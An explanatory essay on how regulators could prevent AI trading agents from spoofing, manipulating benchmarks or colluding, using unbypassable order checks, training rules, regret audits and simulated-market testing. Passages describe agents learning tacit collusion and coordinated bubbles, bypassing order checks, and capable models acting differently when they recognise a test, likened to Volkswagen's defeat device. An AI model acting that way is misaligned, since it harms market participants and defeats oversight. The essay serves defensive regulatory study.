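Some exchanges already delay orders, mainly to reduce the advantage of the fastest traders. According to *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019), TSX Alpha in Toronto introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015 for orders that would trade immediately. Such a delay could disrupt a spoofer who moves the price and has to trade before it moves back. The spoofer in the example order book does not send market orders, so the delay would not affect it directly.

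Batch auctions would change the market more. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* proposes replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions, to end a wasteful competition for tiny speed advantages. As *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the exchange collects sealed orders over a short interval and then trades them all at one price. Because other traders can't see sealed orders, a spoofer who cancels a false order before the auction misleads nobody, and if the spoofer leaves it in, it may trade. The protection would be weaker if the exchange published unfilled orders between auctions, since a spoofer could use those to mislead other traders.

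Prices go stale if the interval between auctions is too long, and some of the advantage of speed remains if it is too short. Several European exchanges run periodic auctions alongside continuous trading, but a spoofer can stay in the continuous market. To prevent spoofing with auctions, an exchange would have to move all its trading into them, which is a drastic change to stop one abuse. Auctions would still not prevent benchmark manipulation or collusion.

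### What a rule could require

The most useful requirement for the deployer is probably to have every order checked by software that the agent cannot change or bypass. The software should check the firm's combined orders in each instrument, including totals on each side of the book, and stop new orders if it fails. Once the regulator had set the limits, this rule would be specific enough that two engineers could build much the same system from it. The limits would have to vary by instrument, because 600 shares is a large order in some books and trivial in others.

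An inspector could verify the check without understanding the agent. They could send forbidden test orders through a copy of the system and compare the live log with the exchange's records. An order that reached the exchange but was missing from the log would show that the agent could bypass the check. Enforcement would also be fairly simple where a broker or exchange can cut off a firm whose check fails.

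The firm could also use the log of rejected orders to detect when the agent itself needs fixing. If an agent tries to exceed the cap thousands of times a day, the firm should find out what in its reward or training market makes those orders profitable. The firm should not rely on the cap alone, since other versions of the same strategy may stay within it.

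## Preventing collusion when no single order is unlawful

A spoofer's false orders appear in its own records, but two colluding agents may send only small, genuine orders, so an inspector who examines either agent alone may find nothing wrong. The harm comes from both agents holding back from competing at the same time.

### How two agents learn to hold back

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on trading. It simulates speculators who know an asset's true value and choose how much to buy or sell. The price moves with the total of all orders, including random ones from "noise traders" who know nothing about the value. A speculator who buys a lot of an underpriced asset therefore pushes the price towards the true value, which reduces every speculator's profit.

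With *I* speculators, where λ is now the price rise per share bought, the model's two benchmarks are

competitive order = (true value − expected value) / ((*I* + 1) × λ)

cartel order = (true value − expected value) / (2 × *I* × λ)

Suppose there are two speculators, a share is worth 12 cents more than expected, and each 1,000 shares bought raises the price by 1 cent. The table leaves out the random orders.

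| | First buys | Second buys | Price rise | First earns | Second earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8 cents | $160 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | 6 cents | $180 | $180 |
| Only the second holds back | 4,500 | 3,000 | 7.5 cents | $202.50 | $135 |

Both agents earn more if both hold back, but either could earn another $22.50 in a single period if it alone stopped holding back. The measure of collusion is how far the agents' profits have risen from the lower benchmark toward the higher one. In this example, the benchmarks are $160 and $180, so agents that earned $175 each would score 0.75.

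Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation. Their agents saw the current value and the previous period's value and price, and chose among 15 order sizes. After each period, an agent updated one entry in its table:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

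*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a paper for the European Central Bank, reports that trading agents earned more than the competitive profit across a wide range of markets, although nothing in their code referred to a rival. This happened when noise was low and when it was high, but not in between. The agents often acted at random at first, and did so less over time. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no agent's strategy had changed for a million periods.

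When noise is low, the agents learn a price-trigger strategy. Early in training, large orders seem best because rivals are trading at random. Once every agent trades heavily, those profits shrink. Each agent then learns from occasional experiments that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. Small orders keep the next price move moderate, so the pattern sustains itself. After a large price move, heavy trading is still the best response, which punishes deviation from the pattern. In the example, deviating earns $22.50 once and costs $20 in each period of heavy trading that follows, so two such periods make it unprofitable.

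This strategy works only if speculators can tell from prices what a rival did. They can easily spot a rise of 7.5 cents instead of 6 when random orders usually move the price by a tenth of a cent, but not when those orders usually move it by 10 cents. The strategy also needs plenty of investors who trade on price alone and ignore news about the asset's value. Without them, speculators have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away what they know, and prices reveal too little.

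When noise is high, the agents hold back because they have learned badly. A large order loses a lot if random orders push the price the same way. The agent then sharply lowers its estimate of how profitable that order size is and stops using it, so it never finds out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky gain has no such lasting effect, because the agent repeats the order and later results correct the estimate. Every agent eventually stops placing large orders, and all of them profit from the shared mistake. Dou and colleagues call this mechanism "artificial stupidity" and the first one "artificial intelligence".

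Under both mechanisms, when there was more collusion, liquidity was lower and prices reflected less of the true value. But the same change to the market or the agent can affect the two mechanisms very differently. The first three rows below give findings from the model and simulations, and the last two are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Change | Price-trigger strategy | Over-cautious learning |
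|---|---|---|
| More speculators | Less collusion | Less collusion |
| More random trading | Less collusion | More collusion |
| Agents that care less about future profit | Less collusion | Little effect |
| No record of past prices | Removes the trigger | Probably little effect |
| More accurate learning | May not help | Less collusion |

A regulator who made prices harder to read, for example by delaying trade reports, might therefore replace one kind of collusion with the other.

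### Planning agents and market makers

The agents in that study react to what happened last. Dou, Goldstein and Ji have also studied agents with an explicit planning module, which predicts how today's trades will change tomorrow's opportunities. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes how several such agents learned to create a bubble together. They bought in tandem, drew in investors who buy because prices are rising, and then sold to them.

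A coordinated bubble is harder to sustain than restraint in placing orders, because once the bubble is large, each agent has an incentive to sell before the others do. If one agent defects early and no bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing it. The agents nevertheless found a layered version of the price-trigger rule that worked when trend-following was strong. In a simulation by Zhou and colleagues, a single institution needed enormous capital to run a similar cycle alone. Several smaller firms might be able to run one together, and a test of one firm's agent would then miss it.

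Evidence on market makers is more mixed. García Arenas extended the Nasdaq model to two market makers and found that their algorithms can learn to coordinate their manipulation of the order book. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (2025) instead set an ordinary profit-seeking agent against one rewarded for minimising its opponent's profit. The second agent took most of the trade and narrowed the average spread, so customers got better prices. The choice of reward therefore matters a great deal, though a regulator could hardly require firms to build agents that aim to hurt their competitors.

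### How far the simulations carry over

Some critics object to the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asks how there can be a secret agreement when the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent. This is a fair point about current law, which ordinarily requires an agreement. It matters less for a design duty, which would focus on the effect on prices and could be applied without accusing anyone of conspiring.

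The amount of training is a more serious problem. Runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle. At one period a second during New York trading hours, the shortest would take more than three years and the longest about 8,500, so no firm's agents will learn to collude by training in a live market. Dou and colleagues reply that firms train in simulators, where they can run that many periods quickly. A full experiment took them up to six hours on 400 processor cores.

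But a simulator contains only the rivals the developer puts in it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) observes that research on algorithmic collusion almost always covers markets where every firm runs the same algorithm, and mostly markets with only two firms. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that some earlier results require rivals to make the same choices when they initialise their agents, which competitors have no reason to do. After correcting for this, the study still reached much the same conclusions about prices.

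A price-trigger strategy that an agent learns by trading against a copy of itself could easily fail against an unfamiliar agent. In the example, an agent that buys 3,000 shares, expecting its rival to hold back too, earns $135 if the rival buys 4,500. Over-caution doesn't depend on the rival's cooperation, so an agent would be over-cautious in any market, but this does less damage when the rival is well trained. In that case, the two agents buy 7,500 shares between them, close to the competitive 8,000.

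Goldstein argues that simulations with AI agents are unusually credible because the agents, unlike human subjects, do not distinguish a laboratory from a real market. But although the algorithm may be the same in both settings, the markets differ, and the results depend heavily on how noisy the market is and who else trades in it.

Nobody has yet shown such collusion between trading agents in a real market, and Goldstein notes that researchers lack data on which firms use which algorithms. The closest field evidence comes from German petrol stations. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) recounts that adopting pricing software raised margins only in markets with more than one station, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting better prices. Petrol stations have few local rivals and can easily see each other's prices. Trading markets with only a handful of dealers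 are the most similar, so regulators should probably look there first.

### Rules on memory, opponents and algorithms

A rule could forbid an agent to observe past prices or its rivals' past orders, since a price trigger depends on remembering such information. The rule would be easy to write, and an inspector could check compliance from the agent's list of inputs. *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) also links memory to above-competitive results among agents that carry out large orders. But in simulations by Dou and colleagues, one period of memory was enough to produce such results, and longer histories strengthened them. The rule would therefore have to forbid even one period of memory, and few trading strategies can work without the last price.

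Even barring agents from keeping any record of past prices would not be enough to prevent collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, simulated two sellers whose Q-learning agents kept no such record. In the most profitable equilibrium of the competitive game, the sellers charged 0.50 and 0.55. In most of 100 runs, they settled at 0.60 and 0.65, and each earned 6% or 7% more than in that equilibrium.

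Varying the training opponents is more promising. A price trigger is worth learning only if rivals reward restraint and punish a lack of it. If the simulated rivals always buy the competitive 4,000 shares, an agent that buys only 3,000 earns $150 instead of $160, so it learns to compete. The duty could therefore require that a simulated rival's next order not depend on the agent's earlier orders. An inspector could test this by changing the agent's past orders in the simulator and checking whether the rivals' next orders change. Prices could still respond to the agent's trades, so the agent would learn realistic trading costs, unlike one trained on a pure replay.

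A rule that only required more varied training opponents would be weaker, because an agent that trains against both forgiving and aggressive rivals may learn to tell them apart and hold back only with the forgiving ones.

Training against fixed opponents does not prevent over-cautious learning, which comes from bad luck rather than rivals' reactions. The remedy is to change the learning algorithm. *Learning to Charge More* cites work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in a simple market, where algorithms that learned only from the actions they took could sustain prices close to a monopolist's. Algorithms that also updated their estimates for the actions they had not taken, using the profit each would have earned, priced competitively. Nobody knows those profits exactly in live trading, but a simulator can calculate them by trying every order size against the same random orders. The agent would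 then keep updating its estimate for a large order that lost money through bad luck, instead of ruling that order out.

A duty to train in this way is precise enough for an engineer to follow, and the inspector could check compliance in the training code. It would probably not remove a price-trigger strategy, because in that case the agents' estimates are roughly right and restraint is profitable. A firm would need both fixed opponents and learning from untried actions. Neither has yet been tested as a safeguard in a realistic order book.

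Banning classes of algorithm by name would be cruder. San Francisco has banned using algorithms to set rents, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang object that the ban also excludes algorithms that would make the market more competitive. A ban on "Q-learning" would be narrower, but a developer could get similar behaviour from a method with another name.

### Auditing the trading record for regret

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose to leave the algorithm alone and examine what it did. Their test uses calibrated regret, which is the extra profit a firm could have made by consistently replacing each of its choices with a better one, while its rivals' choices stayed the same. In symbols, it is

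max over σ of: average over all rounds of [profit from σ(*p*) − profit from *p*]

where *p* is the price the firm actually charged in a round and σ is a rule for replacing prices, such as "whenever you charged 3, charge 2".

Suppose two market makers each choose a margin of 1, 2 or 3 cents a share. In every round, ten customer orders of 100 shares each go to the firm with the lower margin, or are split equally if there is a tie. Both firms charge 1 cent all morning and 3 cents all afternoon, and the morning and afternoon have the same number of rounds. The table shows what the first firm would have earned per round from each margin.

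| | 1 cent | 2 cents | 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning (rival charges 1 cent) | **$5** | $0 | $0 |
| Afternoon (rival charges 3 cents) | $10 | $20 | **$15** |

The bold figures show what it earned, an average of $10. Replacing 3 cents with 2 would have raised the afternoon figure to $20 and the average to $12.50, so its calibrated regret is $2.50 a round. A competitive firm would have undercut its rival to earn that extra money, and the only apparent reason not to is how the rival might respond.

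A weaker test, called external regret, compares the record with the best single margin for the whole day. Here that margin is 2 cents, which also averages $10, so the firm would pass. Hartline, Wang and Zhang proved that, even when neither seller has private information, one seller can lead a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for a substantial share of the time while both still pass this weaker test. But if every firm has almost no calibrated regret, the outcome is close to a correlated equilibrium of the one-round game, in which no firm can gain by departing from the price it chose.

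The audit doesn't depend on how the agents came to hold back. Two speculators who each buy 3,000 shares in the earlier example have a regret of $22.50 a period, whether they learned to do so from a price trigger or a run of bad luck. *Learning to Charge More* shows that high prices can persist without punishment, so an inspector who forces one agent to undercut and waits for retaliation could miss such a case, while the regret test would detect it. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) also recommends a duty to keep this kind of regret low, partly because regulators could enforce it without reading proprietary code.

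### What the audit needs, and what it misses

To calculate regret, the inspector must know what other prices would have earned. Hartline, Long and Zhang obtain this by having the algorithm choose every price at random now and then. The number of rounds that guarantees a reliable result is

2 × ln(2*k*²/α) × (*k* × highest price / *r*)² × (1/π + 1)²

where *k* is the number of possible prices, α is the accepted chance of error and π is the smallest probability with which the firm uses any price. A firm with regret below *r* should pass, and one with regret above 2*r* should fail.

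For the market makers above, with α and π both at 5%, the audit would need about 27 million rounds to be sure of catching the afternoon's collusion. At 100 rounds a second, that is about 12 trading days, which is feasible for an active market maker but not for a fund that trades a few times a day. The firm would also have to pick its margin at random in 15% of rounds. The 2025 version of the audit drops the requirement to try every price, but it assumes the worst about prices the firm never used.

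Calibrated regret is easier to estimate in financial markets than in shops because an exchange records every quote and incoming order. An inspector could often use these records to work out who would have traded at a 2-cent margin, without asking the firm to experiment. Replaying the records in this way would hold rivals' choices fixed, as the definition of calibrated regret requires. The inspector would still have to guess whether a better price would have attracted more customers.

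Costs are the larger difficulty because a firm with high costs has good reason to charge high prices, and the auditor usually knows only a range of possible costs. Hartline, Wang and Zhang estimated the regret of one Q-learning seller whose true cost was 0.1. The estimate was about 0.012 at that cost but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the auditor knew its cost and pass if the auditor considered 0.3 plausible. A market maker's main costs are the risk of holding shares and losses to better-informed traders. These costs change by the minute, and the firm estimates them with models that it could adjust.

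The method also treats each round as separate, but a trader's choices in one round affect later ones. A pension fund that buys slowly to avoid pushing up the price gives up profit in the current round for the sake of later ones. This looks like the restraint of a colluding speculator, even though the fund is acting alone. Planning agents that build a bubble create the opposite problem, because trades that look sensible one at a time may be part of a joint scheme. The audit was designed for sellers posting prices, and the closest match in trading is market making in a single instrument. Applying it to other kinds of trading would require a new definition of what the firm could have done instead.

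### Holding one firm responsible

Any firm can keep its own calibrated regret low whatever its rivals do. A duty based on calibrated regret is therefore a good answer if a deployer objects that it can't control what another firm's agent does. The duty would be to take the profitable chances to undercut that appear in the firm's own record, rather than to prevent collusion.

The test also identifies which firm is at fault when only one is. Hartline, Wang and Zhang discuss a case in which one seller keeps its calibrated regret low and a rival still manoeuvres it into charging high prices. The first seller passes the audit, but the rival fails because its regret is high. Prices could not stay above the competitive level if both firms had almost no regret. A regulator could therefore act against a firm in its jurisdiction even if the other is abroad.

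Failing the audit should not be enough for a penalty, because a firm whose agent is simply bad at trading will also have high regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept this, arguing that good algorithms are available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a poor one. That argument is less persuasive for a market maker that keeps its quotes wide because it fears the next piece of news. It would be fairer if a failed audit shifted the burden to the firm, which would then have to justify its costs or correct the agent.

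The audit is also not quite a design duty, because it tests the trading record, not the program. Hartline, Wang and Zhang give the example of a seller who tosses a coin to decide whether to run a collusive algorithm or a competitive one. If the competitive one runs, the seller passes the audit. The rules on training opponents and on learning from untried actions would apply before launch, when there is no trading record to audit. After launch, the regret test could show whether those rules had worked.

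Together they might also solve the old problem of finding a workable remedy. In a 1988 case about pipe fittings, Judge Stephen Breyer doubted that a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react. Nobody can check whether a human manager has obeyed such an order, but a regulator can order a firm to retrain its agent against competitors that never retaliate, and then measure whether the agent's regret has fallen.

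## Testing agents in simulated markets

Several of the rules proposed so far need a simulated market. One requires an agent to stay under a manipulation score in standard simulated sessions, which somebody has to build. If passing this test counted as compliance, firms would have a clear target and inspectors would have a number to check.

An agent that would manipulate a real market may still pass a test in a simulated one, either because no simulated trader could be fooled or because the conditions in which it would manipulate never came up. A regulator can rely on a pass only if the test makes both unlikely.

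### How to build a market

Simulators differ mainly in where the other traders' orders come from. The simplest kind replays a recording. *TradeTrap* (2025) gave language-model agents $5,000 each to trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks over a month of recorded prices, and added fabricated news to see how their results changed. A replay suits that test because $5,000 would hardly move a large company's share price. But it can't show whether an agent would manipulate other traders, because the recorded traders can't react to it.

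In a rule-based simulator, a developer programs the other traders. ABIDES, an open-source example, passes messages between a simulated exchange and its traders. Nandi and colleagues used its reference market, which has 1,116 agents. Some trade at random, some trade on an estimate of the share's value, some follow trends and some make markets. Prices move only because these traders react to events. An inspector can read the traders' rules, but those rules are the developer's guess at how people trade.

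Statistical simulators draw each new order at random, without modeling individual traders. The probabilities may depend on the current state of the order book. A learned simulator uses a neural network trained on a long record of exchange messages to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. The tester inserts the agent's orders into the stream, and the network generates the messages that follow.

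### Looking real and reacting realistically

Researchers usually judge a simulator by comparing its output with real data. *LOB-Bench* (2025) provides standard comparisons for the gap between the best buy and sell prices, the quantities on offer, the imbalance between buyers and sellers, and the time between messages. It also compares how the mid-price moves after a single event, such as a trade or a cancellation. A neural simulator reproduced most of these price movements, but a simpler statistical one did not.

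But a test for manipulation depends on how the market responds to a whole series of the agent's orders. In real markets, the response to a large purchase split into many small orders roughly follows

price change = daily volatility × Y × (quantity bought / daily volume)^β

with Y and β both about 0.5. When the buying stops, the price falls back to about two-thirds of its peak fairly soon, and to about half after ten times as long as the buying took.

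In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 13 simulators of five Nasdaq stocks against this pattern. They inserted 100 small purchases into the simulated order stream, repeated the run with sales, and took half the difference between the two runs to remove any drift the simulator would have shown without the added orders. In separate runs, they inserted ten orders and then stopped, to see whether the price came back. The table shows some of the results for the chipmaker AMD.

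| Simulator | Difference from real order data (0 = none) | β | Y | Price move remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real market | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | one-half to two-thirds |
| Replay | 0.060 | no response | no response | no response |
| Queue-reactive (statistical) | 0.445 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 112% |
| S5-120M (neural) | 0.142 | 0.66 | 2.24 | 119% |
| Mamba3 (neural) | 0.106 | 0.87 | 7.65 | 116% |

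The replay looks most like the real market but doesn't react to trades. Of the two neural simulators, Mamba3 resembles the real data more closely, but its prices respond more than three times as strongly as the other's. All five neural simulators in the study had a β above 0.5 on every stock, and none showed a credible fall in price after the buying stopped. The researchers tentatively attribute the lack of a fall to short memory, because by the time the buying ends, the network's input no longer includes the price from before it began.

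These errors could change which agents pass the test. In the neural simulators, buying about 2,000 AMD shares in small orders moved the price by between 0.17% and 0.70%. An agent with a large contract tied to the closing price could move that price at an unrealistically low cost, and might fail the test for conduct that would be unprofitable in a real market. By contrast, prices in the queue-reactive simulator hardly respond to orders, so an agent that would push a real closing price might not try to in the simulator, and pass.

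Developers can correct some of this by hand. *Deep Learning Meets Queue-Reactive* (2025) improved a statistical simulator's price response by giving it information about the recent balance of buying and selling. In *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation*, Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi (2026) keep a running total of that balance, give trades less weight as they age, and let the total influence later orders. Their simulated prices, like real ones, rise less and less steeply as a purchase goes on and then partly fall back. The method is for shares whose best bid and offer are usually one price step apart, so a regulator would need another method for other shares.

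A spoofing test also needs a simulated market that responds realistically to orders that never trade. Nandi and colleagues measured this response in ABIDES by placing visible orders close to the best price, tracking the mid-price and then cancelling the orders. They compared the result with a prediction based on the real order book for Microsoft shares on one day in 2012. The table gives the price move after one second, as a fraction of half the gap between the best bid and offer.

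| Quantity displayed, relative to the typical best-price quantity | Move in ABIDES | Prediction from Microsoft data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 2 times | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 6 times | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The two figures agree well for small orders but differ by a factor of nearly three for the largest. The false orders in the example order book were far larger still, at 50 times the quantity at the best price. It isn't clear which figure is more accurate, because the prediction, like the Nasdaq model of Cartea and colleagues, treats one trader's misleading orders as an ordinary imbalance. Regulators may have better evidence in the records of traders they have prosecuted, because they know which orders were false and can see how the market responded.

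### Who trades in the test market

The choice of simulated traders can determine a test's result. Wang and Wellman used two kinds. A "zero-intelligence" trader takes its own estimate of the share's value, adds or subtracts a random margin, and offers to trade at that price. It doesn't use the order book, so false orders cannot change its price. A "belief-learning" trader uses recent orders, both those that traded and those that didn't, to estimate the chance that an order at each price would trade. False orders distort these estimates, which the trader uses to pick the price with the best expected gain.

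Spoofing would not affect prices in a test market made only of zero-intelligence traders, so an inspector would find no price effect even if the agent tried it. More probably, the agent would never try spoofing and would pass the test.

A firm could defend such a market by saying that nobody knows how many real traders read the order book. Wang and Wellman avoided guessing by simulating hundreds of combinations of trading strategies, recording what each strategy earned, and looking for mixtures in which no trader could gain by switching strategies. In a range of markets without a spoofer, these mixtures included belief-learning traders, who read the order book. Their presence also made prices more accurate and increased the total gains from trade. A simple spoofer could then push prices in its intended direction. When the traders could adapt to the spoofer, fewer of them read the order book,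 but some still did, so the market remained vulnerable.

In a test market without book readers, some traders would therefore start reading the book if they could choose. A regulator could use the same procedure to set the mixture of traders for each test, rather than leaving that decision to the firm. It would also need to check what kind of book readers the firm uses, because there is a subtler way to game the test. Wang and Wellman also designed belief-learning traders that ignore the price levels where false orders are most likely, and a firm could fill its test market with these and still truthfully report that every trader reads the book.

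Tests for other abuses need different setups. A test for benchmark manipulation has to give the agent an outside contract whose value depends on the closing price. A test for collusion needs rivals that reward restraint and punish competition, though the training market should exclude such rivals.

*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested language models in a classic laboratory market where only their own orders set the price, and found that they did not trade as people do. This makes them a doubtful source of varied, human-like traders for simulations, but they could still stand in for other language-model agents, which may be growing more common in live markets.

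*Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) built a market of that sort, in which ten language-model agents could trade, message each other and launch new tokens. The researchers gave them roles such as promoter, insider and market maker, along with hostile tactics. Screening each request separately stopped some direct attempts but could not show that the behaviour was safe, because the harmful pattern was spread across several agents and a whole episode. A test that records only the orders of the agent being tested would also miss that pattern.

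### Searching for the worst day

A tester who draws market conditions at random will spend most of the time on ordinary days. Adversarial testing uses each result to choose the next scenario. For a trading agent it might go like this:

1. The tester describes a scenario by a few settings, such as volatility, the number of waiting orders, the agent's starting position and the time left before the close.
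2. The agent trades in a few random scenarios, and a recogniser scores its orders in each.
3. The tester takes the scenario with the highest score, changes one setting and runs the agent again. If the score rises, the change stays.
4. When no change helps any more, the tester starts again from another random scenario.
5. The tester reruns the worst scenarios with new random numbers, in case a high score was luck.

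An agent might manipulate the market only when it holds far too many shares, the order book is thin and the close is ten minutes away. A simulator with five settings of ten values each has 100,000 combinations, and random sampling would rarely hit the bad ones. A search can find them in steps if its score rises a little as each condition is met. But if the agent shows no sign of manipulation until all three are met, the score stays flat until then and the search does no better than random sampling.

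The settings also need realistic limits, because a search that can set volatility to any level will eventually find a market so strange that an honest agent trades badly in it.

Researchers have so far applied such searches more to the controls around trading agents than to the agents themselves. Nandi and colleagues searched for order schedules that gained from moving the price without setting off an alert, and larger searches sometimes found schedules that gained more. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) tested a simulated marketplace first with cheats that followed fixed rules and then with a language model instructed to do damage. The researchers wrote six versions of the instructions, using what they learned from each failure. One early version had very little effect, but the last cut the honest traders' gains by 13.3%. Stopping at the early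 version would have made the marketplace seem much safer than it was.

When a search finds no failures, that result depends on how hard the tester looked. A rule would therefore have to state how many scenarios the tester must try, and preferably assign the testing to someone who gains from finding failures. The firm's own language model may refuse to take this role. When Nandi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to play the adversary, it declined in all 240 rounds.

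*TraderBench* (2026) instead uses a fixed sequence, in which an agent trades cryptocurrency on price data that the testers have manipulated in four progressive ways. This tests whether the agent can withstand manipulation, which a firm might well want to know, but an agent that can may still manipulate markets itself.

### What 10,000 clean days prove

A search can find failures but can't say how often they would happen. For that, the tester needs a large random sample of days. Suppose an agent manipulates on a fraction *p* of days. If the days are independent, the chance of 10,000 clean ones in a row is

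(1 − *p*)^10,000

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/10,000, so after 10,000 clean days the tester can say with 95% confidence that the daily rate is no higher than about 0.03%.

Even a rate this low allows many episodes of manipulation when there are many agents. If 500 agents each trade 250 days a year, they trade a total of 125,000 days, and a rate of 0.03% allows about 37 episodes a year. The table shows how likely an agent is to pass at different true rates of manipulation.

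| True daily rate | Chance of 10,000 clean days | Episodes a year across 500 such agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | less than 0.01% | 125 |
| 0.03% | 5% | 37 |
| 0.01% | 37% | 12 or 13 |
| 0.001% | 90% | about 1 |

The test reliably rejects agents that manipulate often but is poor at detecting those that do so rarely. Lowering the limit to one episode a year across all 500 agents would require about 375,000 clean days from each agent. Live testing can't reach this scale, since even 10,000 trading days take 40 years.

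Simulation is faster, but the more elaborate simulators still take a lot of computing time. The neural simulators in Nigmatulin and colleagues' study took between 39 seconds and 12 minutes on one high-end chip to generate 40,000 messages, which cover only a small part of a trading day for AMD stock. They also drift when they run on their own, in one case by 251 price steps over a run of that length. A tester who wants to simulate hundreds of thousands of full trading days will have to use a simpler market.

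The calculation also assumes that the recogniser detects every episode. If it misses half of them, a clean record is consistent with twice as many, or about 75 a year. Byrd's recogniser would also falsely flag a busy, honest market maker three or four times a day, so no such agent could ever have a clean record. Any allowance for these false alarms would weaken the guarantee.

A large number of runs can contain few independent observations. Suppose a firm runs 500 random variations of each of 20 recorded days. If variations of the same day always turn out alike, the 10,000 runs provide only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit on the daily rate is 14%. Nigmatulin and colleagues count trading days, not runs, for this reason. When they used fewer than five days, their margins of error were often narrower than those from the full sample but included the full-sample value only 40%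 to 68% of the time. Nandi and colleagues likewise grouped their language-model results by market path, because repeated runs on one path are not independent.

The live agents are not independent of each other either. If many of the 500 use the same underlying model, the 37 episodes could all happen on one afternoon, when those agents receive the same news, instead of being spread over the year.

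The assumption that simulated days resemble live ones is even weaker. If an agent manipulates whenever a certain kind of crisis occurs, and such a crisis comes one day a year, its true rate is 0.4%, more than ten times the limit. The agent will still pass any number of simulated days if the simulator never produces that crisis. Nandi and colleagues moved some order schedules from simulated prices to real Nasdaq prices, which were two to four times as volatile over a minute. Without order limits, schedules that had never triggered an alert did so in 16 to 23 of 30 periods.

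### Firms that know the test

If the regulator publishes the test scenarios, a firm can train its agent on them. The agent then learns to behave well in those scenarios but perhaps not elsewhere, and the 0.03% limit no longer applies because it assumes that the test days are a fresh sample. A firm can cause this problem unintentionally. Even without training on the scenarios, developers will overfit the test if they try many versions and keep the one with the best result.

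Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad agent will pass. An agent with a true rate of 0.03% has a 5% chance of passing, but a firm that submits 14 equally bad versions has a better than even chance that at least one will pass.

A regulator can publish how it generates scenarios without publishing the scenarios. The firm would hand over a fixed copy of its agent before the regulator draws the random numbers that determine the test days. The regulator should count every attempt and ask for a longer clean record after each failure.

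New scenarios do not solve everything, because capable models may behave differently when they recognise a test.

The history of vehicle emissions testing shows how firms respond to a test they know in advance. For many years, European regulators tested new cars in a laboratory, using a fixed pattern of speeds that lasted about 20 minutes. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that the gap between laboratory and real fuel consumption grew from less than 10% in 2001 to about 40% in 2015. Most of that required no fraud, since carmakers could legally prepare their cars for the test, for instance by fitting low-resistance tyres.

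Volkswagen went further, with software that used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was in a laboratory, and turned the emissions controls fully on only then. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by driving the cars with portable measuring equipment. Although its cars had been certified, the company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

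The European Union responded by adding a test on public roads, starting with new models in September 2017. The route and traffic vary within set limits, so a carmaker can't tune the car to one exact pattern. At first the rules allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides, because real driving is less predictable.

A small live launch, which EU rules already require, is a trading agent's equivalent of a car's road test. It is less conclusive than a road test for emissions, because instruments can measure nitrogen oxides directly, whereas a recogniser only estimates how much an agent's orders resemble manipulation. A few weeks of trading also contain few unusual days. But the supervisor can compare the agent's live behaviour with its behaviour in similar simulated conditions. If the agent cancels many more large orders in one setting than in the other, either the simulator is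 wrong or the agent treats the test differently from real trading, and the firm should find out which before it raises the agent's trading limits.

### Official simulations and sandboxes

Central banks are already simulating markets with AI agents, but to test for risks to the financial system rather than for manipulation or collusion. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Bank of England said it was working with other authorities on these risks. According to Bruce (2026), in *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, the tests would focus on "herding", in which many agents sell at once and make a fall in prices worse. The letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, also describes AI scenarios that would feed into the Bank's wider stress tests. By October the Bank was considering stress tests of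 AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, launched the main simulation project in June. Its Innovation Hub is working with the Bank of England and the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the project will put language-model portfolio managers into a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. It will study how they interpret information and divide their money between assets, and what makes their decisions more or less alike. The BIS plans a working prototype and a report, with an experimental framework and measures of agents' behaviour.

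Project Logos will not certify any trading agents. Its portfolio managers decide what to own, so a study of them could find herding but provide no evidence about spoofing, which happens at the level of individual orders. However, the partners intend the simulator to be reusable, and supervisors would learn a good deal about running such markets.

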